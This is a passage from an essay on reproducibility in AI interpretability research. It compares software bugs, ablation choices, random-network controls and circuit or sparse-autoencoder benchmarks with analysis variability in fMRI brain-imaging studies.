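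### Errors that changed published results

There seems to be no published case in which an error in TransformerLens, NNsight or SAELens overturned an interpretability finding. This may be because such errors are rare or do little harm, or because few people rerun old experiments on new versions. Two documented cases come close, but both involve code that researchers wrote for their own papers.

In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles. They measured how strongly attention heads in a small two-layer model used the output of earlier heads. The measure was the Frobenius norm of a product of weight matrices, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To save time, their library swapped the order of the matrices. That works for the trace and the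 eigenvalues, but not for this norm. For example, let

A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [1 0; 0 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. AB contains only zeros and has norm 0, while BA equals A and has norm 1.

The mistake affected one diagram, making the model look simpler than it was. The diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding several later "induction heads", which continue repeated sequences. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The main finding about induction heads still holds, but Elhage and colleagues say the error affects their interpretation of the section on that model.

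The second case had wider consequences because other people used the code. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes a fact in a language model by editing the weights W of one layer. It represents the prompt as a key k, averaged over several random prefixes, and the new answer as a value v. The paper gives the change in the weights as

Δ = (v − Wk) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

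where C summarises the keys of ordinary text. The released code instead used the key of the bare prompt, k₀, in two of the places:

Δ = (v − Wk₀) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀)

The divisor in the first formula is always positive and is small only when the key is small, but the divisor in the second can come close to zero whenever the two keys point in different directions. For example, if C is the identity matrix, k is (1, 0) and k₀ is (0.01, 1), the divisor is 0.01 instead of 1, which makes the change to the weights about a hundred times too large.

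Early in 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli) reported that in long series of edits made with the standard implementation, a single edit sometimes ruined the model. The paper called these "disabling edits". Two other groups independently saw the same thing, so it looked like a property of the method. Two months later, *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the collapse to the code. After 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J, the original code scored 57.5 out of 100 overall, and the version that followed the published formula scored 80.2.

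When each edit was made to a fresh model, the two versions scored 89.3 and 92.2. The mistake was therefore hard to notice in ordinary use, and it mattered most in an experiment that ROME's developers hadn't focused on. Gupta and colleagues add that the corrected method still degrades a model gradually over many edits. As with cluster tests in SPM and FSL, agreement between groups was weak evidence that their results were correct, because the groups shared the source of the error.

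### How a correction reaches finished papers

Fixing a library's code doesn't correct the papers that used it, and brain imaging has an unusually well-documented example of what correcting a paper takes. In 2019 Claude Bajada and colleagues published a study of the lengths of nerve-fibre connections in 76 people, using the software package MRtrix3, which represents each connection as a chain of points. When the points are evenly spaced, the software can calculate a connection's length by multiplying the spacing by the number of gaps. But Bajada's team had warped the brains onto a common template, which stretched some gaps more than others, so the software needed to measure each gap and add them up.

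Robert Smith, one of the package's developers, had added an option for this at Bajada's request. *Notes on fiber length measurements* (Bajada, Smith and Caspers, 2022) explains that the option didn't do what Bajada and Smith thought it did. It measured only the middle gap in the chain and assumed the others were the same. For a chain with gaps of 2, 1.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 millimetres, it would give a length of 5 millimetres instead of 8.

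Bajada found the error by accident after the paper had been accepted. For a new project, he used a different command that first spaced the points evenly, and he got different lengths. He reported this on the package's public forum. Smith found the cause, wrote a fix that another developer reviewed, and announced it on the same forum. The team then repeated the original analysis. The main conclusions did not change, and some differences between brain networks became clearer. The researchers uploaded corrected data to a new page and linked to it from the old one.

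The journal's usual short erratum did not fit, because it normally corrects a mistake by the authors or the publisher, and neither was at fault here. Bajada and colleagues instead wrote a full article about the bug, which also served as the correction and appeared three years after the original paper. They argue that papers should be as easy to revise as software, and that routine revision would make it less embarrassing to admit an error.

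In some ways interpretability is already closer to this. Elhage and colleagues put a notice beside the faulty diagram and published the old and new versions together at the end of the article. Researchers can also replace a preprint. The current version of *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), a study of attention heads in GPT-2 and similar models, reports that an earlier version compared models using data from one head that its authors now know to be confounded. Blog posts are even easier to change. In *stefanhex s shortform*, stefanhex compared SAEs with k-means, a simple clustering method. He edited the post after two readers found errors, including a different definition of explained variance. He thinks the corrected result is evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

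In all three cases the authors learned of the problem and chose to correct their work. Interpretability seems to have no regular way of telling researchers that a library they used in an older paper had an error. Release notes reach people who are about to upgrade, and someone with a finished paper has little reason to read them. Researchers who pin their library versions so that others can reproduce their work also keep the bugs in those versions.

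Bajada and colleagues recommend that papers report the exact versions of their software, so that readers can judge whether a bug found later matters. If a study uses a wrapper such as TransformerLens or nnterp, readers need the versions of the wrapper, transformers and PyTorch, as well as the number format and the type of processor. Library developers could list the models, versions and hooks that each numerical fix affects, so that authors can check their papers. Where the weights and code are public, rerunning an affected experiment should be much easier than reanalysing a brain study whose scans weren't kept.

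## When different software gives different answers

Researchers who all use the same library share its mistakes, but if they use different libraries, they may get different results from the same data and have to work out why. Brain-imaging researchers have measured how large these differences can be by analysing the same scans with different software.

### Three fMRI studies in three packages

In 2019 Alexander Bowring, Camille Maumet and Thomas Nichols reanalyzed three published fMRI studies in AFNI, FSL and SPM, following the original methods as closely as each package allowed. In one study, 16 people pumped up a simulated balloon for money and lost it all if the balloon burst. In another, 21 young adults listened to stories about people with false beliefs and about out-of-date photographs. In the third, 17 people had to look away from a target, sometimes for a reward. FSL couldn't run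 the group analysis for the third study without a restrictive assumption, so the team used only AFNI and SPM.

They compared the significant regions in two maps, A and B, with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If one map has 1,000 active voxels, the other has 600, and they share 400, the Dice coefficient is 0.5. The coefficient ranges from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for identical maps. Between packages, the published coefficients ranged from 0 to 0.684. Correlations between the full maps, before thresholding, ranged from 0.429 to 0.747. The strongest effects usually appeared in all three packages, such as activity in the anterior insula during the balloon task, but weaker effects often differed between them.

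Some of this disagreement came from the team's own mistakes, which affected 5 of the 14 analyses, according to NISOX's *Errata for Software Comparison*. In three AFNI analyses, the scripts passed on each person's test statistics instead of the estimated strength of the response. In two FSL analyses, the scripts compared how the brain responded to the questions after the stories, instead of to the stories themselves. After the corrections, the highest Dice coefficient rose to 0.769 and the highest correlation to 0.896, but the lowest values stayed the same. The team needed a separate set of scripts for each package, and they recommend a common way of describing a model that any package could read.

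To find out where the packages diverge, Bowring, Nichols and Maumet (2021), in *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results*, built 59 analyses, many of which combined stages from different packages. They changed one stage at a time to see how much each mattered. In the balloon study, the most important stage was the signal model, which turns the timing of events into an expected blood-flow response. Switching from AFNI's or SPM's signal model to FSL's gave maps with a Dice coefficient below 0.35. In the false-belief study, switching from AFNI's to FSL's made almost no difference (0.94). The model of the noise in each person's scans mattered more in that study, and the group analysis mattered more in the third. The model of slow drifts in the scanner's signal hardly mattered in any study.

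Bowring and colleagues suspect that the signal model mattered so much in the balloon study because its design included overlapping predictors, which SPM and FSL separate differently. If so, standardising one stage across packages would help some studies and do little for others. Bowring's team had only 15 to 21 people per study and no way to tell which package was right. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) still describes the root causes of such differences as an open question. Germani's team has released results from 24 pipelines run on 1,080 people so that others can study the problem with more data.

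Thresholding can also make small differences look large. In one comparison from the false-belief study, two maps had a correlation of 0.93, but their Dice coefficient for decreases in activity was 0 because one analysis had found two clusters of decreased activity and the other had found none.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

Bowring's team tried to keep everything except the software the same. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) instead let 70 teams analyse the same scans however they normally would. The scans came from 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles with possible gains and losses. Each team had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses, each predicting activity in a particular brain region.

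No two teams used the same analysis. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result, while for each of three others only 5.7% did. Teams agreed less on the remaining five, for which between 21.4% and 37.1% reported a significant result. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%.

Software may explain some of this. The odds that a team using FSL reported an effect were 6.69 times those of a team using SPM. If 20% of SPM teams had reported a given effect, for example, about 63% of FSL teams would have. But the comparison involved only 21 FSL teams and 23 SPM teams, the teams also differed in many other choices, and a second statistical check gave inconsistent support for the result. The smoothness of a team's final map was a more reliable predictor. Teams with smoother maps were more likely to report an effect, but how much smoothing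 teams deliberately applied was not a significant predictor. The extra smoothness probably came from other steps, such as the correction for head movement.

Some teams also made mistakes. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that were negatively correlated with the main group's. Four of these teams had failed to separate the response to the size of a possible gain from the brain's general response to the task.

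The full maps agreed better than the yes-or-no answers. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found evidence for four of the nine hypotheses. For three of those four, at most 37.1% of the teams had reported an effect, so a majority vote would have missed them. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that hiding everything below the threshold makes fMRI look less reproducible than it is. They recommend showing weaker results faintly instead. This seems a fair objection to counting yes and no answers, but the full maps also differed between teams. The average correlation between two teams' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, depending on the hypothesis.

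Researchers also expected more positive results than the teams reported. Before the results were public, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran betting markets on the share of teams that would report each effect. The average prediction was 60% among people from the teams and 69% among other researchers, but for every hypothesis except one, at most 37.1% of teams reported the effect.

Different software can lead to the same conclusions. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* gives an example from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

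### How the choice of ablation changes a circuit's score

Interpretability researchers can get different answers about the same circuit in the same model. To test a circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) divides this procedure into six choices. The last column shows how Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 small.

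| Choice | Main options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, features | heads |
| What to ablate | whole components, connections between two components, or full paths | whole components |
| Replacement value | zero, an average, random noise, or a value from another prompt | an average |
| Token positions | all, or only some | only some |
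| Direction | damage a normal run, or restore a corrupted one | damage a normal run |
| Which parts | the circuit, or everything else | everything else |

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already compared a few such choices, but Miller and colleagues compared more. They looked at seven earlier papers and found that no two had used the same combination.

Wang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the correct and incorrect names' scores the circuit preserved:

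recovered = 100% × (gap with the circuit alone) / (gap with the full model)

Wang and colleagues obtained a score of 87% for their circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, the scores were substantially higher, with a median well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. This result is awkward because ablating connections at particular token positions best fits the original claim, which described the circuit as a set of such connections. Scores were lower when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with values from another prompt or ablated at every position. They were higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first, and they rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the average.

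Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts, and that the percentages for a few individual prompts were in the tens of thousands.

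fMRI packages are all supposed to estimate the same brain activity, whereas two ablations can both be correct and answer different questions. Replacing a head's output with its average removes what varies between prompts but keeps what they have in common. In the "Mary and John" sentences, every prompt calls for a name, so an average preserves the information that the next word should be a name. Setting the output to zero removes that information too. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend setting the output to zero for researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to produce a name, and using an average for those interested only in which name the model chooses.

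### Later evidence on circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices at once for the same model and task, including how to find the circuit and how to test it. He used Miller and colleagues' library and took every setting from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met his criteria. He then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common to its late layers.

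Some of this disagreement comes from the circuits' sizes, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections, but by this measure a 10-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,000-connection one shares just 1% with it. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements. The statements still disagreed about the layers 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the circuits contained information about the model, but not enough to ensure that two analysts would reach the same conclusion. These comparisons all used one library, so using the same software doesn't guarantee the same answers. One of the seven methods for finding circuits also crashed every time on the library's own standard task.

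*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests a milder explanation, that circuits with different parts can carry out the same computation. Mahale checked for this and found almost no agreement in how his circuits behaved. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the inputs, whereas Mahale changed the analysis.

Some of the most extreme scores may say little about the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace them to the division in the formula. They measure a circuit's error on a prompt as

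|1 − (change with the circuit) / (change with the full model)|

where the change is how far the model's preference moves when the input is switched from a corrupted prompt to the normal one. If the full model's preference moves by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.84, the error is 0.05. If they move by 0.01 and 0.05, the difference is still 0.04 but the error is 4. Miller and colleagues had worried that a circuit with such scattered scores might match the model only on average. Wu and colleagues think the scatter is mostly harmless.

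However, they found that the model used different circuits when the same task was expressed with different sentence templates, and some of these circuits had almost no connections in common. The choice of prompts also matters when the template stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found from random resamples of the same prompts shared 56% of their connections on average.

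Strong effects can persist when the ablation method changes, much as strong brain activity still appears when the software package changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) is about models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads removed this behavior completely, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, an average or a value chosen for each prompt. Some researchers now run such checks routinely. The main experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) replace outputs with zero, and a second set uses averages. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites Miller and colleagues and includes a similar check.

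A high score may also mean that the test was easy. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, activation patching made good scores much easier to get than averages did, but produced less satisfying circuits.

### Is one tool better than several?

A simple model shows what a field can gain from using several tools. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose N studies measure the same quantity with m tools, and each tool is used in an equal share of the studies. Every tool shifts all of its users' results by an error of its own, with standard deviation t. Each study also has an independent error with standard deviation s. The variance of the average result is then

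t²/m + s²/N

If t = 0.3, s = 1 and N = 100, the variance is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 for one tool and 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04 for three. Running 1,000 studies with one tool only lowers the variance to 0.091.

Using only one tool also makes the problem harder to detect. The 100 studies would differ only because of their own errors, so their average would seem accurate to within about 0.1 (one standard deviation). The true figure is about 0.32, because the tool's error is the same in every study and so doesn't show up as disagreement between them. If the studies were divided among three tools, researchers could compare the three groups and see that something was wrong.

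The gain is smaller when most people use the same tool. If researchers used SPM, FSL and AFNI in the proportions that Yeung found, the three packages would reduce the error only as much as 2.4 equally popular packages would.

It is smaller still when the tools share an assumption. If the errors of any two tools have a correlation of ρ, then m tools are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three tools count as 1.5, and the variance in the example is 0.07 instead of 0.04. Even an unlimited number of tools would count as only two. For false positives in cluster tests, SPM, FSL and AFNI were probably worth little more than one package, because all three made the same assumption about noise. NNsight and nnterp likewise count as one tool for any error in the Hugging Face code that both of them run.

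Averaging also makes sense only when the tools measure the same thing. Zero ablation and mean ablation measure different things, so researchers should report a circuit's two scores separately instead of averaging them. Pooling also can't correct a mistake that most of the analyses share. The methods in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* assume that every pipeline is correct, but four teams misspecified their models of the gambling task.

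Maintaining several tools takes more work than maintaining one, and each tool has fewer users to find its bugs. Using several also gives researchers more chances to make mistakes, as Bowring's team discovered. One well-tested library is probably enough for most work in a field, as long as somebody repeats the important results with software that doesn't share its code.

### Replication within one library

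A replication in the same library can still reveal a lot. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeats a 2024 study by Francesco Ortu and colleagues, which tested what models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. One prompt reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model can continue with either "Apple" or "Google". Ortu's team had found that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives. Both teams loaded their models through TransformerLens, and Dotsinski's team started from the original code and fixed errors in it.

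Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and in Pythia 6.9B, a larger open model. Ortu's team had said that they kept only prompts whose facts the model knew, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right answer to just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main findings held after they filtered the prompts properly. The claim that the model stores the fact at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone", did not hold for Pythia in either team's results.

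Other findings didn't generalise well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised. In GPT-2 small, changing the heads Ortu's team identified had little effect on prompts about subjects that were rare in the original data.

So the replication tested the data, the scripts and how far the conclusions extend to other models and prompts, but not TransformerLens itself. If the library had used the wrong position encoding for Pythia, or credited one head with another's contribution, both teams would probably have got the same wrong answer. The new team might have noticed the error, but only if they had used a later version that fixed it and compared the numbers closely.

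The team could also have checked the library by rerunning a few prompts through NNsight or plain Hugging Face code and comparing the scores and the effects of changing the heads. This would have taken far less work than repeating the whole study. If the numbers had differed, they would have known to look at the software first, because the prompts and the model's published weights would have been the same.

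## Testing tools on cases where the answer is known

Researchers can learn more by running a tool on a case where they already know the answer than by comparing two tools or two circuits that disagree, because the comparison doesn't show which is right. In the simplest version there is nothing to find, as with the resting-state scans in *Cluster failure*, so anything the tool reports is an error. But a tool that never reports anything would pass this test, so researchers also need to build in a mechanism and measure how much of it the tool misses.

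### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They tested every voxel separately. Some voxels seemed to respond to the task, but none did after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Bennett argued in the study that anyone who tests every voxel should correct for multiple comparisons. Nichols's estimate that about 13,000 papers didn't do so suggests that researchers needed this advice. People often misquote the study as evidence that fMRI can't be trusted. Taylor and colleagues think its only figure encourages this mistake, because it shows the uncorrected result, while the corrected one appears only in the text.

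The original data are lost, so Taylor's team scanned another dead salmon, this time with a flashing checkerboard. They again found clusters before correction and none after. They add that noise could sometimes produce a cluster that survives correction. A single scan can show that an error is possible, but measuring how often it happens takes thousands of analyses.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

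Interpretability researchers can test their tools on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, much as brain imaging researchers tested theirs on a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which probes, SAEs and circuit methods produced plausible explanations of such networks.

The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights. For each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens. They then reduced each layer to its main directions of variation and correlated these with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p below 0.05. This repeats the error shown in the salmon study, because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests. They don't expect the correlations to survive such a correction.

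A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment with some success. Even random weights give "wonderful" and "awful" different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with good reviews. The probe therefore found real information about the text, but nothing that the network had learned to compute.

SAEs raise a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of them with random weights. They scored the features automatically by having a language model label each one and measuring how well the label predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the trained and random models got similar scores, and the SAEs reconstructed their activations about equally well. For example, a feature that responds to a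 single word could get a high-scoring label in either kind of model.

### How much survives a comparison with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a simple test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and counts the number k of copies that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

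If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach p = 0.048 if none of them does as well as the trained network.

The paper tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies each. In the first, probes read sentiment from trained BERT on 1,000 sentences. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies, although the later layers came closer. In the second, probes read parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat the usual baseline of always choosing the most common answer.

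The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The random copies kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and probes on the randomised layers still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random ones, so the trained layers add some information about geography, but much of what a probe finds is already in the embeddings.

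A p-value above 0.05 for sentiment doesn't mean that BERT learned nothing about it, and one below 0.05 can still be a false positive. If someone tested twelve layers separately and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Results from neighbouring layers are related, so the true chance is lower, but the tests still need the correction for multiple comparisons that the dead salmon study made famous in brain imaging.

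### Is a random network the right control?

The right control depends on the claim. Someone who wants a working sentiment detector may not care whether the information comes from the embeddings or from later layers, so chance accuracy is a reasonable baseline. But to claim that BERT computes sentiment in layer 9, a researcher needs to rule out that sentiment was already readable from the embeddings or an earlier layer.

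A random network can also be too weak a control. Outperforming it shows that training made a difference, but a network trained on an unrelated task might outperform it too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore lists other controls, including shuffled labels, partly trained models, networks with one randomised block, and random rotations of the activations. Rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons because it mixes the neurons together, but it doesn't work for linear probes, which can learn the rotated directions.

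Another approach is to randomise the tool. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned a model's features, these should do much worse than ordinary SAEs. They did almost as well:

| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | SAEs with restricted random parts |
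|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of these SAEs were less random than they sound. In one version, training could turn each feature's direction up to about 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of 0.8), which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. The result is stronger evidence against the scores than against SAEs, since a good score evidently doesn't require freely learned features.

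### When several explanations fit equally well

More data and better corrections reduce estimation error, which comes from a limited sample or too many tests. They don't help when several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes it as the deeper problem for interpretability.

The paper gives a tiny example. A network receives an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is

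Y = A or B

so Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If a researcher zeroes everything except A, the output still always equals X. The same is true if she keeps only B, or both. All three circuits have an error of exactly zero, and running a million more inputs won't separate them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because A and B are the same size.

The researcher can tell the circuits apart by setting X to 0 and forcing A to 1. The full network then outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B still outputs 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A, which leaves the circuit with both. Until she has run these experiments, she should report that either pathway is enough rather than pick one.

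Large networks often have backup pathways like these. They could explain why ablating three important name mover heads in GPT-2 small barely changed its preference for the correct name. The interventions to try are obvious in the example, but in a large network the backups may work only on some inputs, and finding the right experiment is an unsolved problem.

The false positives in Bennett's salmon study disappeared after a standard correction. A random-network test can remove their equivalents in interpretability, but it can't distinguish between two circuits that both pass, so the comparison holds only in part.

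### Circuits planted in small transformers

Researchers need networks with known circuits to test whether a method recovers the right one. A tool called Tracr can make such networks by turning short programs into transformer weights. These networks are unusual because most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on them might fail on a network that learned from data.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic test cases by training new transformers to follow known circuits, using activation patching during training. They patched a component in the known circuit and its counterpart in the new network, and rewarded the new network for giving the same output. They also patched components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output, to keep the network from computing part of the answer there. The collection has 86 small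 transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences.

The team tried five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, did better (p ≈ 0.0004) than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. EAP with integrated gradients, a faster method, did about as well as ACDC.

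The training may have influenced this ranking. The planted networks had unusually small gradients, probably because the team trained them until they matched their circuits perfectly, and small gradients could put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The planted circuits also aren't perfectly clean, because some components outside them mattered when the team replaced activations with zeros, although only components inside them mattered when it used averages.

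A method can fail on a planted circuit and still do well on a learned one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) included a planted network of the same kind as InterpBench's in a larger benchmark. It scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. Patching every connection individually scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of the random rankings, but had the best score of all on the same task in the real GPT-2 small. The team used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may be part of the reason. InterpBench's developers say that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large language models, which seems reasonable but is less certain given this result.

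### Benchmarks on ordinary models

Most of MIB uses ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, whose true mechanisms nobody knows. It has four tasks: the "Mary and John" sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. For a circuit C in a network N, it calculates

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

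where m is the gap between the scores of two answers and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 3.4 with the circuit and 1 with everything ablated, f is 0.8. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of ten sizes and measures how far f is from 1 on average. Random circuits in GPT-2 small were off by 0.75, and the best methods by 0.02 or 0.03. Random circuits are a helpful control here, because they show that the good scores aren't easy to get.

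The other part tests methods for finding where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A researcher proposes some features, replaces their values with those from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes as expected. For Gemma 2 on the colour questions, a method trained with examples of the value succeeded 77% of the time, averaged over layers. Choosing among ordinary neurons gave 63%, and choosing among SAE features gave 51%. The trained method had the advantage of building its features for this purpose, but the neurons had no such advantage and still did better than the SAE features.

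One of MIB's tests shows why a planted answer can be better than an agreed one. The team expected models to store a "carry the one" value when adding two-digit numbers, but no method found it in Gemma 2, and the methods found only faint signs of it in Llama 3.1. Because the mechanism wasn't planted, the researchers couldn't tell from this test whether the methods had failed or the models add numbers in some other way.

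### When the benchmark is wrong

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard benchmark for SAEs in *SAEBench*. They tested more than 200 SAEs of seven types in eight ways, including on practical uses such as making a model forget something. They found that gains on the usual measures didn't reliably bring gains in practice. "Matryoshka" SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating one concept from another, and their advantage grew as the SAEs got larger.

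There is no known answer to check these measures against. Chanin (2026), who had helped write SAEBench, tested six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Part of his audit used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which combine 16,384 planted features. He trained 35 SAEs on these activations, each with room for 4,096 features, and built one more by hand that contained exact copies of 4,096 planted features.

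A good measure should rank the perfect SAE first, but one called SCR scored it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR starts with a classifier that confuses two traits, such as a person's profession and gender, and measures how much of the confusion disappears when the researcher removes features related to the unwanted trait. When Chanin removed 500 features instead of the usual 10, better SAEs tended to get lower scores (a correlation of −0.64). A related measure, TPP, had almost no correlation with quality at its usual setting.

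SCR and TPP also failed on a real model, Gemma 2. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse. Both measure how well an SAE separates concepts. Matryoshka SAEs had done very well on this kind of test, so researchers should check that advantage with other measures.

Even sound measures can be too noisy to detect the small differences that researchers usually care about. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those measured only reconstruction. On nine others, a different design scored best in each of the three training runs, so a researcher who trained each design once would have reported a winner determined mostly by luck.

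Reconstruction is a consistent measure, but it can consistently fail to show whether an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, yet three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Artificial tests like these assume that activations are sums of separate features, which is the theory behind SAEs. Real models may be messier, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their own artificial test as a minimum that an SAE design should pass.

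### Can a score recognise the better circuit?

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of scrutiny to circuits. To find a better circuit, researchers need a score that rates better circuits higher, but they usually assume that a better search is enough.

The team used fourteen tasks, ten from InterpBench and four in language models where people had already described a circuit. They found circuits with four search methods, with 30 runs per task, and compared pairs of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then checked on 100 new prompts which circuit in each pair more often gave the full model's answer (or, for one task, a correct answer).

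In the four language-model tasks, when activations were replaced with ones from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. With all methods pooled, the rate was 18.0% for this kind of replacement, 27.6% when activations were replaced with averages, and 41.2% when they were replaced with zeros. The corresponding rates in the InterpBench tasks were lower, at 8.7%, 12.0% and 28.9%.

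Many of these mistakes had little effect. With activations from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuit agreed with the model only 1 or 2 percentage points less often, on average. The two measures also capture slightly different things, since a circuit can match the probabilities well and still get a close call wrong. The losses were larger with zeros, averaging almost 12 points for one search method.

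Geng and colleagues suspect that the replaced activations disturb the circuit itself, because its components still receive input from outside. They tested this on 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts, restoring some of the original outside activations. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on the new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the high success rate is partly due to the number of attempts. It would help to know how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

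Even the perfect score wouldn't prove that a circuit is the true mechanism, because the study judges circuits by their answers, and two different mechanisms can give the same answers. Published circuits aren't a reliable standard either. The one for completing Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34% of the new prompts, and several of the automatic searches found circuits that did better.

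### What a standard benchmark can narrow

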